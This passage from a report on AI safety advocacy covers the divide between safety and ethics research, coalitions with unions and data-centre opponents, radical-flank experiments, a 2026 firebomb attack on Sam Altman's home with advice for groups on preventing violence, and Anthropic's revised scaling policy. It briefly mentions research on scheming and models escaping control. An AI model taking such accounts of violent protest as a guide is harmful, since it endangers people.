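Other results suggest a fairly modest gap. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% in a randomly labelled network. The figure for pairs of ethics researchers is only 15.0%, so they are slightly less likely to be connected this closely to each other than to safety researchers.

### Why most papers ignore the other field

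Co-authorship doesn't show what researchers think of each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at how they write about each other in 3,555 papers. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the rest from an earlier collection of safety papers and from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. They sorted the papers into four modes of engagement:

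| Mode | Discusses the other field's views | Combines the two fields' concerns | Typical paper | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | Argues that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems lack | 32 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | Uses a safety method to study whose values a model should follow | 59 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | No | Yes | Puts ethical and safety concerns side by side without discussing how they conflict | 72 |
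| Disengagement | No | No | Stays within one field's problems | 3,373 |

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. An engagement score of 1 meant the paper never mentioned the other field, 2 meant it named the field in passing, 3 meant it discussed the field's positions, and 4 meant those positions were its main subject. Integration scores ranged from 1 for a paper that used only one field's way of thinking to 4 for one that built a joint method or proposal. On both scales, a 3 or 4 counted as a yes. Of the papers whose full text was available, 95.4% were classed as disengaged.

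Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement between their scores and the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own score if the reasons convinced them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Because the later figures partly reflect the influence of the model's reasons, the counts for the three small modes are rough. The count for the large mode is more reliable, since 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

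Silence is weak evidence of hostility, though. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores don't show whether anyone refused. A paper on how image classifiers cope with noisy data scores 1 and 1 even if its author admires AI ethics. A paper also counts as disengaged if it cites ethics research respectfully in its introduction but doesn't discuss it further. Most specialists write about their own problem, and the study doesn't compare its results with other neighbouring fields, such as machine translation and computer vision.

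Open hostility was rare, and 26 of the 32 confrontational papers came from the ethics side. The two fields also stay apart for ordinary reasons. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*, which looks at research with human participants, a method with a longer tradition in AI ethics. The main obstacles to such research were time, money and access to participants, and many researchers also mentioned tensions with their mentors or institutions. Technical researchers valued these studies less and worked across disciplines less often. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, so their sample probably leaves out people with no interest in the other field.

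The two fields already overlap on the question of whose values a model should follow. About 31% of the 59 bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging papers dealt with making models robust to attack.

Safeguards would be a good place for safety teams and ethics researchers to start working together. Earlier research cited by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that methods for reducing toxic language can make a model biased against marginalised groups. Both groups of researchers should want to know whether a filter fails some users and which ones, and they could test this together without agreeing on the probability of extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend connecting the two fields only through shared problems like this one. Merging the communities or their worldviews may be impossible, and they think it could cause both fields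 to lose independent lines of inquiry.

### The charge that AI safety serves a narrow group

Some critics object that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms, and also think AI safety was built around the interests of a small elite. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) summarises the historical case that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made for this view in 2024. They link prominent people in the field to seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace these back to the eugenics movement and its ranking of people by intelligence. They also see a religious pattern, in which believers promise a technological paradise, warn of an apocalypse, and then race to build the AI first.

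Silva adds a theory and a count. The theory comes from Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all humanity. If AI safety does the same, Silva argues, its researchers will call some people's suffering a catastrophe and other people's suffering bias. To test this, Silva had language models classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025:

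| | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Rely on automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Study people directly | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race. This is partly because the study classed work on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a safety problem for the most advanced models, so a safety researcher's paper on racial bias would usually have counted as ethics. Silva acknowledges this and also reports results that don't depend on the labels. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, and 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers. The study didn't count discussions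 of race outside the abstract.

The most useful evidence for a safety team concerns its own methods. Several papers found that toxicity filters, and in one case alignment training, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers were published as ethics research, so a safety team that never reads ethics papers could miss a defect in its own product. Most AI companies' safety frameworks also have no threshold at which discrimination triggers extra safeguards, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it.

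Defenders of AI safety can reply that an idea's history doesn't settle whether it is true. A model that escapes its makers' control is dangerous whoever first worried about it, and human extinction would wipe out every group. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar argument in 2023, when he said being replaced by cleverer machines was a more serious threat to humanity than bias. This is a good reply about extinction for anyone who finds extinction reasonably likely, but it doesn't help with the choices researchers make in the meantime, such as how often a filter may wrongly block one dialect.

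Silva's own numbers also weaken part of the accusation. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. If fear of catastrophe were crowding out research on racial harm, there should be more papers on those topics. Many authors may still have been worried about catastrophe, since 35% of the papers were on interpretability, which some people study for that reason. But whatever the motive, most of this research measures models rather than people. A team could correct that by testing its safeguards on a wider range of users.

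Some people in AI safety share the concern about who is missing from the field. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded the Frame Fellowship, asked in Transformer how people unlike Singh could know what solution would help. The same article cites a survey in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Yet few women hold technical jobs in the field, so AI safety may be failing to recruit some of the people most ready to join.

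### Unions, parents and opponents of data centres

Outside research, a very broad coalition already exists on paper. The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for protecting children and families, preserving human agency and preventing a few people from gaining too much power. According to AIChief, its supporters include the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, along with Christian leaders, left-wing Democrats and the parents' group Parents RISE!. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, both signed it, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute helped organise the meeting behind it.

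People this different can sign because the principles don't commit them to any particular law. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, helped launch a similar effort for organisations working on labour, climate, immigration and children's online safety. The effort leaves the concrete proposals to those organisations.

Disagreements appear once someone makes a specific demand. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the leaders of many of the biggest American unions joined Bernie Sanders to attack "AI oligarchs" and call for workers to have more control. But construction unions are building the data centres and struggling to recruit enough apprentices. Fortune (2026) reported in May that these unions defend the projects in local disputes and legislatures, and repeat the industry's argument that America is in a race with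 China.

By August, blue-collar and white-collar workers were increasingly on opposite sides of the dispute over data centres, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). In November, Stephen Lerner was still urging the labour movement to oppose them, in Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026).

A safety group therefore can't treat "the unions" as one ally. If it campaigns for a halt to data centres, it may win over some teachers and office workers but will probably lose electricians. A demand for outside tests of AI models doesn't threaten construction jobs, so both groups could support it. Jacobin also suggests that the building trades and their critics could reach an agreement, because public opposition gives construction unions leverage to demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits.

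Opponents of data centres have had the most success. More than 230 organisations backed a national moratorium in a letter to Congress, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026). New York's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in the same month that Food & Water Watch announced its new coalition. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) describes campaigns winning in both Republican and Democratic areas.

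Parents may be even easier to approach, because protecting children has support in both parties. But one ally's demand can hurt another. Spitfire News criticised Humans First, the political advocacy group, because one of its organisers had praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's plan for AI. Blackburn also co-sponsors the Kids Online Safety Act, and according to Spitfire News she has strongly hinted that the bill's real purpose is to keep information about LGBTQ people from children. A gay or transgender supporter could reasonably see that alliance as a threat. Organisers should find out who fears a bill before endorsing it to please its supporters.

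### Humans First's case for a broad coalition

The Center for AI Safety incubated Humans First and gave it a start-up loan, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Humans First launched in March 2026 as a nonpartisan group, with a left wing run by Alex McCoy, a progressive organiser, and a right wing run by Amy Kremer.

McCoy argues in Transformer that the industry's money gives it political influence that AI safety groups can't match by persuasion, so they need to join forces with people who already have some power. McCoy expects those people to fight hardest over what directly affects them, such as jobs, surveillance, children or a data centre. McCoy calls these issues "symptoms" and says the disease is a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody. On this view, people who fear extinction are opposing the same group.

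Transformer illustrates the approach with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, and a company is building a data centre behind the neighbourhood school. Nobody knows what the teenager does on ChatGPT, and an older child wants to leave college and work in construction. Each has a different reason to listen. John Sherman of the AI Risk Network, whose main concern is extinction, wants safety advocates to reach people through worries like these.

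Warnings about unaccountable power probably appeal to far more people than warnings about extinction, but either danger can exist without the other. A publicly owned laboratory with elected managers could still build a machine that nobody can control, and a private company could use obedient machines to dominate everyone else. A coalition against powerful companies might therefore be satisfied by new taxes or a breakup of the largest firms, neither of which would make a model safer. Leicht worries about this risk of capture, which a safety group can reduce by saying publicly which extra rule it wants.

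In an early test of this approach, Humans First planned protests against data centres in at least 13 places for 18 July 2026, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Some drew about a dozen people and others several dozen, in great heat or heavy rain, according to Techstrong IT. Turnout was no better than at the field's own marches, so taking up a popular issue did not draw a crowd. The organisers mainly wanted to connect local campaigns that had worked separately, and those contacts may matter more than one day's attendance.

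Keeping both wings together also looks difficult. By June, Axios was describing Humans First as a conservative organisation, and the group said it was fighting for an "America First AI policy". That slogan will put off many people on the left, even though Kremer says the movement belongs to neither party.

Opponents of data centres don't all want the same law either. Humans First's *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, which appears to be a draft of the group's campaign page, attacks secret deals but rejects a national moratorium. Food & Water Watch wants one. Members of the two groups could be on the same side at a county hearing and then lobby against each other in Congress.

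### The dispute over water

Many people oppose data centres because they think they use enormous amounts of water. Andy Masley, an effective altruist who worries about advanced AI, has spent more than a year arguing that most of these claims are wrong. According to his figures, quoted in Willison's *The AI water issue is fake*, American data centres used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, or about 0.2% of the national total of about 132 billion. Most of those data centres served the ordinary internet rather than AI.

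Some popular claims about AI's water use were badly wrong. One bestselling book overestimated it a thousandfold, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Masley's *More Perfect Union videos are wildly deceptive on data center water use* describes a clip implying that running a Meta data centre in Georgia had drained the state's water. The real problem was sediment that got into nearby groundwater during construction.

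Opponents can also cite accurate figures. The largest data centres use as much as 5 million gallons of water a day, according to Truthout. Willison's post quotes a figure of 422 gallons a day to support an average American's way of life, so one such site could use as much water as nearly 12,000 people. That could be a serious problem in a small, dry county even if data centres' share of national water use is tiny. Experts told Undark (2025) that people often misunderstand how data centres use water, and that in many places total consumption is less of a risk than the public thinks. Undark still considered the subject worth attention, because companies are building more data centres while the Trump administration weakens environmental rules.

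The useful question at a county hearing is therefore how much water this building would take, from which source, and in the driest month. People can't answer it from the national percentage or a story about Georgia.

Water remains a powerful rallying point regardless of how much of it AI uses. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* explains that everyone needs water, so people who defend it don't have to discuss trade-offs, and anyone who disagrees looks heartless. This puts a safety organiser in an awkward position. Suppose a hundred residents are ready to sign a petition because they believe a data centre will empty their wells. The organiser knows it won't, but correcting them could mean fewer signatures.

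Masley thinks the organiser should correct the false figures anyway. AI safety already asks people to believe very strange things about the future, and someone who catches a campaigner misleading them about a simple statistic has no reason to trust those claims. False figures would also attract recruits who are careless with evidence, in a field that depends on judging uncertain evidence well. And people who think AI is a wasteful toy may find it harder to imagine that it could be dangerous, though Masley bases this last point on conversations rather than a survey. He knows of no AI safety group that uses the false figures.

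A correction from an outsider can also sound like contempt for the residents' whole complaint. The organiser can avoid some of that by supporting the valid parts of the complaint while correcting the figure. For example, residents are right to want to know the company's name and its expected water use before the county votes. Humans First's complaint about shell companies and confidentiality agreements doesn't depend on the water figures.

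Masley also doubts that blocking data centres makes AI safer. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked centres elsewhere. Developers train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knew of no successful campaign against any of them. Blocking other centres would mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while training continued. He would reconsider if the backlash led to a national moratorium and strict export controls.

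His greater fear is that voters will see a ban on data centres as the toughest position on AI, so a politician could take credit for one and ignore the models themselves. Events since then don't fit this very well, because members of Congress put forward their strongest proposals yet for regulating models within a month of November's ballot defeats for data centres. But legislators may still settle for the easier measure, a ban on data centres.

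### When a shared demand is enough

People can often work together while disagreeing about why. How much they need to agree depends mostly on how many decisions they will have to make together afterwards:

| Kind of cooperation | What the partners need to share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defeating one proposal | The demand | Opposing a ban on state AI laws |
| Exchanging evidence | Rules for checking it | Testing whether a toxicity filter fails speakers of one dialect |
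| Signing a declaration | Broad principles | The Pro-Human AI Declaration |
| Negotiating a bill | The demand, and a view of what to give up first | A law that covers both discrimination and loss of control |
| Sharing a budget or organisation | A ranking of harms | Choosing between bias audits and research on scheming |

The Senate's 2025 vote against the ban on state AI laws is the simplest case of cooperation, because Bannon's followers and left-wing critics of the industry had no further obligations to each other once the ban was gone.

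Negotiating a bill is harder. Suppose parents, ethics researchers and a safety group all support a law on testing AI models. A senator offers to vote for it if the sponsors keep the tests for harm to children and drop the ones for loss of control. The parents would get what they wanted, but the safety group would get almost nothing. The reverse offer would satisfy the safety group instead. Partners who support the same bill for different reasons should decide before the talks start which provisions each of them can't give up, and what they will do if a legislator offers to satisfy just one of them.

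A shared organisation would have to choose between its members' priorities every time it set a budget. An AI ethics researcher who thinks extinction from AI is a fantasy and a safety researcher who expects it within ten years can't both be satisfied with how it spends its next million dollars. They can still test a filter and publish the result together, and apply separately for their other grants.

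## Dealing with confrontational protest and violence

Militants often share an AI safety group's goals, while parents and trade unionists may want a different law. The group objects to the militants' methods, such as blocking a road or threatening an executive. Moderates can't control what militants do, but may still gain or lose support because of it.

### How militants can help or harm moderates

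The radical flank effect is how a movement's confrontational wing helps or harms its moderate wing. It can help by making moderates look reasonable, since a lobbyist with a petition seems mild next to someone who breaks windows. It can also harm them if people who dislike the window-breaking decide that the whole movement behaves that way. Historical evidence rarely shows which happened in a given case. For instance, when moderates start to succeed, impatient members may turn to militant tactics to stand out, and those tactics then seem to have caused a success that began before them.

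Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided that problem with two online experiments on 2,772 people. Participants read a randomly assigned description of one campaign group, then a description of a second, moderate group that was the same for everyone. In the climate experiment, the first group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Its goal also varied, from phasing out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years to ending all fossil fuel use within one year.

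| Experiment | What participants rated | If the first group was peaceful | If the first group was militant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | Support for the moderate group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Animal rights | Support for the first group itself | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Climate | Support for the moderate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate | Willingness to act for the moderate group | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The experiments used different scales, but in both the moderates gained about 0.14 standard deviations in support. A gain that size would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 56th. In the animal rights experiment, the militant group lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. Neither experiment found any loss of support for the wider cause.

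Only the first group's tactics reliably affected support for the moderates. Pursuing an extreme goal peacefully did not significantly raise that support, so PauseAI's demand for a halt may do little to make a request for outside audits look modest. The moderates also gained less when the first group had both extreme goals and extreme tactics, as real militants often do, though that difference could be due to chance.

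The experiments probably made participants more likely to contrast the two groups, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because they read about both within minutes of each other. A newspaper reader might learn of an arson attack in April and a safety group in June, and remember only that both were against AI.

In *The Radical Flank* (2024), Dasch, Bellm and colleagues used a single fake newspaper article instead. In Britain, 485 people read about a protest over university catering, and in the United States, 455 read about one over fracking. According to Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*, the British participants read about a nonviolent movement, a violent one, or one with a radical flank. Readers felt more similar to the moderates when they could compare them with radicals, and so supported them more. The radicals lost support, and the strength of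 people's support depended on how much they already sympathised with the cause. The American experiment was too small to settle much, because it had about 150 people for each of three versions of the article, and detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations takes about 800 per version.

None of this directly tests Leicht's claim that moderates benefit only if the public sees them as clearly distinct. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain more if they openly distance themselves from militants. They also expect the gain to shrink, or even become a loss, if opponents convince the public that the two groups are the same. But in their study, the moderates never mentioned the militants, and no opponent tried to link the two. Participants could also easily tell "Climate Action Today" from "Global Warming Warning", whereas PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race are much easier to confuse.

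### Insulate Britain

In autumn 2021, members of the climate group Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group later said its direct action had failed to achieve its goals. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, according to Transformer, and more moderate groups working on the issue then made progress and won policy changes.

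This is fairly good evidence that unpopular protest can draw attention to an issue, but weak evidence that it helped moderate groups. Gas prices were rising steeply at the time, which gave householders and ministers another reason to care about insulation, and we can't observe what would have happened that winter without the roadblocks. A stronger case would need polls of support for the moderate groups before and after each protest, and some way to separate the effect of fuel bills from that of the protests.

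Moderates also had a familiar remedy ready when ministers became interested. An AI safety group hoping to benefit in the same way would need a bill ready when legislators became interested. Sitting in a road is very different from attacking someone's home, so even a convincing result for Insulate Britain would not apply to arson.

### From hunger strikes to a firebomb

The hunger strikes of 2025 were confrontational, but the strikers put only themselves at risk. Michaël Trazzi told Transformer that Gandhi had inspired his fast outside Google DeepMind. Climate activists had used hunger strikes to press governments, whereas the AI strikers pressed the companies directly. Trazzi thought this meant coming every day and "actually being annoying". He saw the media and online attention as a sign of public support, though people can also pay attention to a protest they dislike.

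In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a senior member of Stop AI reportedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. The details were still unclear when Transformer reported the incident a few days later, so it is poor evidence about Stop AI's other members.

The protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 was peaceful. Transformer described the crowd as earnest, mostly male and nearly all white. Nate Soares of MIRI and Holly Elmore of PauseAI's American branch spoke. On one sign, a protester wished that the company's chips would "chip and shatter", but demands at such protests were cautious. For example, protesters called on chief executives to promise to pause if every other company did.

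At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. According to SFist (2026), it hit a security gate and started a small fire, which security staff put out, and nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, prosecutors say, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. He allegedly carried a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives. Fortune (2026) reported that court documents quoted his writing about "our impending extinction". Within two days, police arrested two more people over shots fired at the house. The two reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama, and police released them while the investigation continued.

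Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson (Rodriguez, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). The state charges carry up to life in prison (The Next Web, 2026, *He carried a kill list of AI CEOs*), and he also faces federal charges. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). In June police were trying to identify a young woman they considered a possible accomplice, who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

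On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not seeking it at that stage.

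### How PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety responded

PauseAI had to respond to the attack because Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages on its public Discord server, an online chat forum, over a couple of years. His username was "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and called violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for".

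PauseAI already banned illegal activity, which made that statement easier to believe. Suffragettes and civil rights campaigners drew attention by openly breaking laws and accepting arrest, but the ban denies PauseAI's members that tactic. Transformer expected nonviolent lawbreaking to divide the movement as it grows.

Before the attack, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, the former television producer, a little over two weeks after hiring him as director of public engagement. According to Transformer, podcast clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". The Center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut down the companies' work.

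The Center was right to end the arrangement. Its director of public engagement speaks for it, and it can't expect an audience to hear "burn them down" as a call for regulation. But Sherman stayed in the field and now leads the AI Risk Network, so his departure protected the Center's reputation but didn't stop him from speaking about AI risk. The Center could have avoided the episode by listening to more of his recordings before hiring him.

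### Whether talk of extinction leads to violence

Transformer describes how a young man convinced by warnings that superintelligent AI will kill everyone might see burning down one executive's house as the lesser evil. The writings that prosecutors attribute to Moreno-Gama fit that account. But millions of people have heard the same warnings and attacked nobody. If the defence is right about Moreno-Gama's psychosis, the warnings may have shaped his fears without being enough to make him dangerous.

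Altman suggested that a critical profile in *The New Yorker* might also have played a part in the attack, though he said that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to SFist. Many of the people who cheered the attack online were outside the AI safety community. Internet users had earlier made a folk hero of Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. People can evidently applaud violence because they are angry at rich executives, without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

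Transformer argues that political organising would reduce the danger of violence by giving angry people something lawful to do. It points to climate campaigners, who have described an existential threat for decades without causing the attacks on oil executives that one might expect. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because climate change unfolds over decades and involves thousands of companies, while warnings about AI often give a deadline of a few years and concern a handful of well-known executives.

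The known cases don't clearly support the argument either. Moreno-Gama had already found a group that offered lawful protest, and his defender said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against AI's dangers, according to the Associated Press (2026). The person suspected of the November threat was reportedly a senior activist. Membership doesn't prevent every threat. But helping to run a local branch is more of an outlet than posting in a chat forum, and other people in the branch might notice that someone is unwell. Nobody can count the people who would have become violent without a group.

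Both claims could be true, since warnings might make a few people more willing to accept violence while organising makes them less so. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to read one of four texts:

| | No action suggested | Lawful action suggested |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral text about AI** | Group A | Group B |
| **Warning about extinction** | Group C | Group D |

Researchers would then ask everyone whether violence against AI executives could be justified. If warnings radicalise people, approval should be higher in group C than in group A. If a lawful outlet helps, approval should be lower in group D than in group C. If 5% of group A and 7% of group C approved, detecting the difference would take about 2,200 people in each group, by the same standards as for testing a message.

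Approving of violence in a survey is far from committing it, so researchers would also need a dated record of threats and attacks against AI companies, including the motives given in court documents. If warnings about extinction cause violence, threats that mention extinction should increase more than threats about jobs or data centres after bursts of publicity, such as those of September 2025 and September 2026. If organising prevents violence, threats should fall in towns where a local group opens, relative to similar towns without one. Attacks are so rare that collecting enough cases could take years, and police and company security teams would have to share what they know.

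### What a group should decide in advance

A ban on all illegal activity is the simplest rule for members and the easiest to explain to a reporter. A group that permits civil disobedience needs a more detailed rule, which could allow sit-ins but forbid threats, property damage, and any protest at someone's home. Members should agree to the rule when they join and know who can suspend them for breaking it.

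A moderate group shouldn't encourage a separate militant wing in the hope of benefiting from the contrast. The expected gain is small, it depends on the public believing the two are separate, and an attack can kill someone. If the group wants nothing to do with militants, it should say so before any attack, refuse to hold joint events with them, and ask its donors whether they also fund militants.

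Forum moderators have to do more than ban violent language, because a dangerous member may give them little to go on. Someone who posts thirty-four messages over two years averages fewer than two a month, and a username taken from a novel proves nothing. Moderators should look for a named target, a request for a home address, talk of weapons, or an argument that violence has become necessary. Two people should share the job so that one can respond at night, and they should save a threatening message before hiding it.

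The group should also draft a public statement before any attack happens. The statement should condemn the violence without adding that the attacker had a point, and disclose any connection to the attacker that the group knows about, such as forum posts, before a journalist finds it. It should leave motives and diagnoses to the court. Members should take the same care with ordinary speeches and placards. A joke about shattering chips can sound serious after someone has thrown a firebomb. A speaker who warns of extinction can add a lawful request, such as writing to a legislator about a particular bill.

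Not every offence calls for expulsion, so it helps to agree on responses beforehand:

| What happens | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| A speaker uses a violent metaphor | Correct it publicly the same day; stop using the speaker if it happens again |
| A member argues that violence is justified | Suspend the member and talk to them privately |
| Someone names a target or describes a plan | Call the police, warn the target and keep the messages |
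| A partner organisation excuses an attack | End joint events and funding, and announce it |

Expelling a member who seems unwell may cut them off from the only people who know what they have been saying. The group can remove that person from its forums and events but still ask one trusted member to stay in touch, help them find medical care, and call the police if the person starts talking about a target.

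## Recognising and preventing mission drift

A group can keep militants out and still end up doing something its founders never intended. Suppose a charity that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour starts selling tests to the companies that build them. The companies mostly want tests of customer-service chatbots. After four years, most of the staff work on those, although nobody proposed giving up the original purpose.

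### Telling drift from a change of plan

Drift happens without a deliberate decision, but a justified change of plan can alter the work just as much, so the size of the change is a poor guide. These questions work better:

- Did the group write down its purpose before the change? Otherwise members tend to remember the purpose as whatever they are doing now.
- Did particular people decide on the change, on a known date, and announce it?
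- Did they give reasons connected to the purpose? "Our funder prefers it" explains a decision without showing that it helps.

The charity would have passed if its trustees had announced in the second year that chatbot tests would pay for the other work and take up at most 30% of staff time. Members could then have objected when the share reached 40%.

A group can also check whether a long series of changes to its rules has gone mostly in one direction. If new evidence were equally likely to support a stricter or a looser rule, ten loosenings in a row would happen about one time in a thousand. The world may have changed in one direction, but a group whose revisions all make its own work easier should have to explain why.

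Passing these tests shows only that a group made its decision knowingly. The decision can still be a bad one, even if the group made it openly and explained it well.

### Whether warnings about AI helped start the race

The most serious criticism of AI safety outreach is that it helped create the companies its advocates now worry about. The evidence about the founders' motives is strong. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman praised the book on his blog in February 2015. That May, he wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. In December the two men and several researchers announced OpenAI, a nonprofit that was supposed to develop AI for everyone's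 benefit.

Bostrom had warned in the book that a race would tempt developers to neglect safety. Altman and Musk took the danger seriously and still concluded that they should compete. Organisers who brief rich or powerful people face the same problem, because learning that AI could be immensely powerful gives a listener a reason to build it as well as to fear it.

The evidence about what would have happened otherwise is much weaker. Google already owned DeepMind, and in 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Powerful models would probably have arrived without OpenAI, though perhaps later and with less publicity. Concern about AI therefore probably helped to start the race in its present form, but nobody can say how much sooner powerful models arrived as a result.

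OpenAI tried to guard against racing by promising in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a project qualified. In 2021 several of its former staff founded Anthropic, partly because of disagreements over safety, and the two companies have competed ever since.

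Daniel Filan, an expert interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, compared this history to the oil companies being founded by people who worry about climate change. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Scott Alexander similarly imagined a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one community and went to the same parties.

The comparison fails in one important way. Burning oil does harm from the first barrel, whereas the worst harm from AI would come from systems more capable than today's. An AI company could therefore build useful models now and plan to stop before they became too dangerous, but that plan depends on the company being willing to stop.

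### What people inside the companies can do

Employees can study the strongest models, which researchers elsewhere often can't do. They can also influence other companies by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

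Anthropic's 2023 safety policy was the first of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. The policies also served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Companies also have evidence that outsiders lack. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and became the first leading company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Outsiders could hardly have found the code figure themselves. But a company chooses what to disclose, and warning that its model is alarmingly capable also advertises the model.

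Insiders can resign publicly if they lose confidence. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September because he thought both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. His warning carried weight because he had worked at both, so insiders may have the most influence when they leave.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

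Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. The company called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

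Anthropic removed that language on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained what had gone wrong with the old policy:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
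- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so a warning from one company was unlikely to produce rules for all of them.
- The safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. A report from the research organisation RAND described the strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund compared the old and new policies in detail:

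| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | An implied promise to pause | No such promise; regular reports explain the risks and why Anthropic went ahead |
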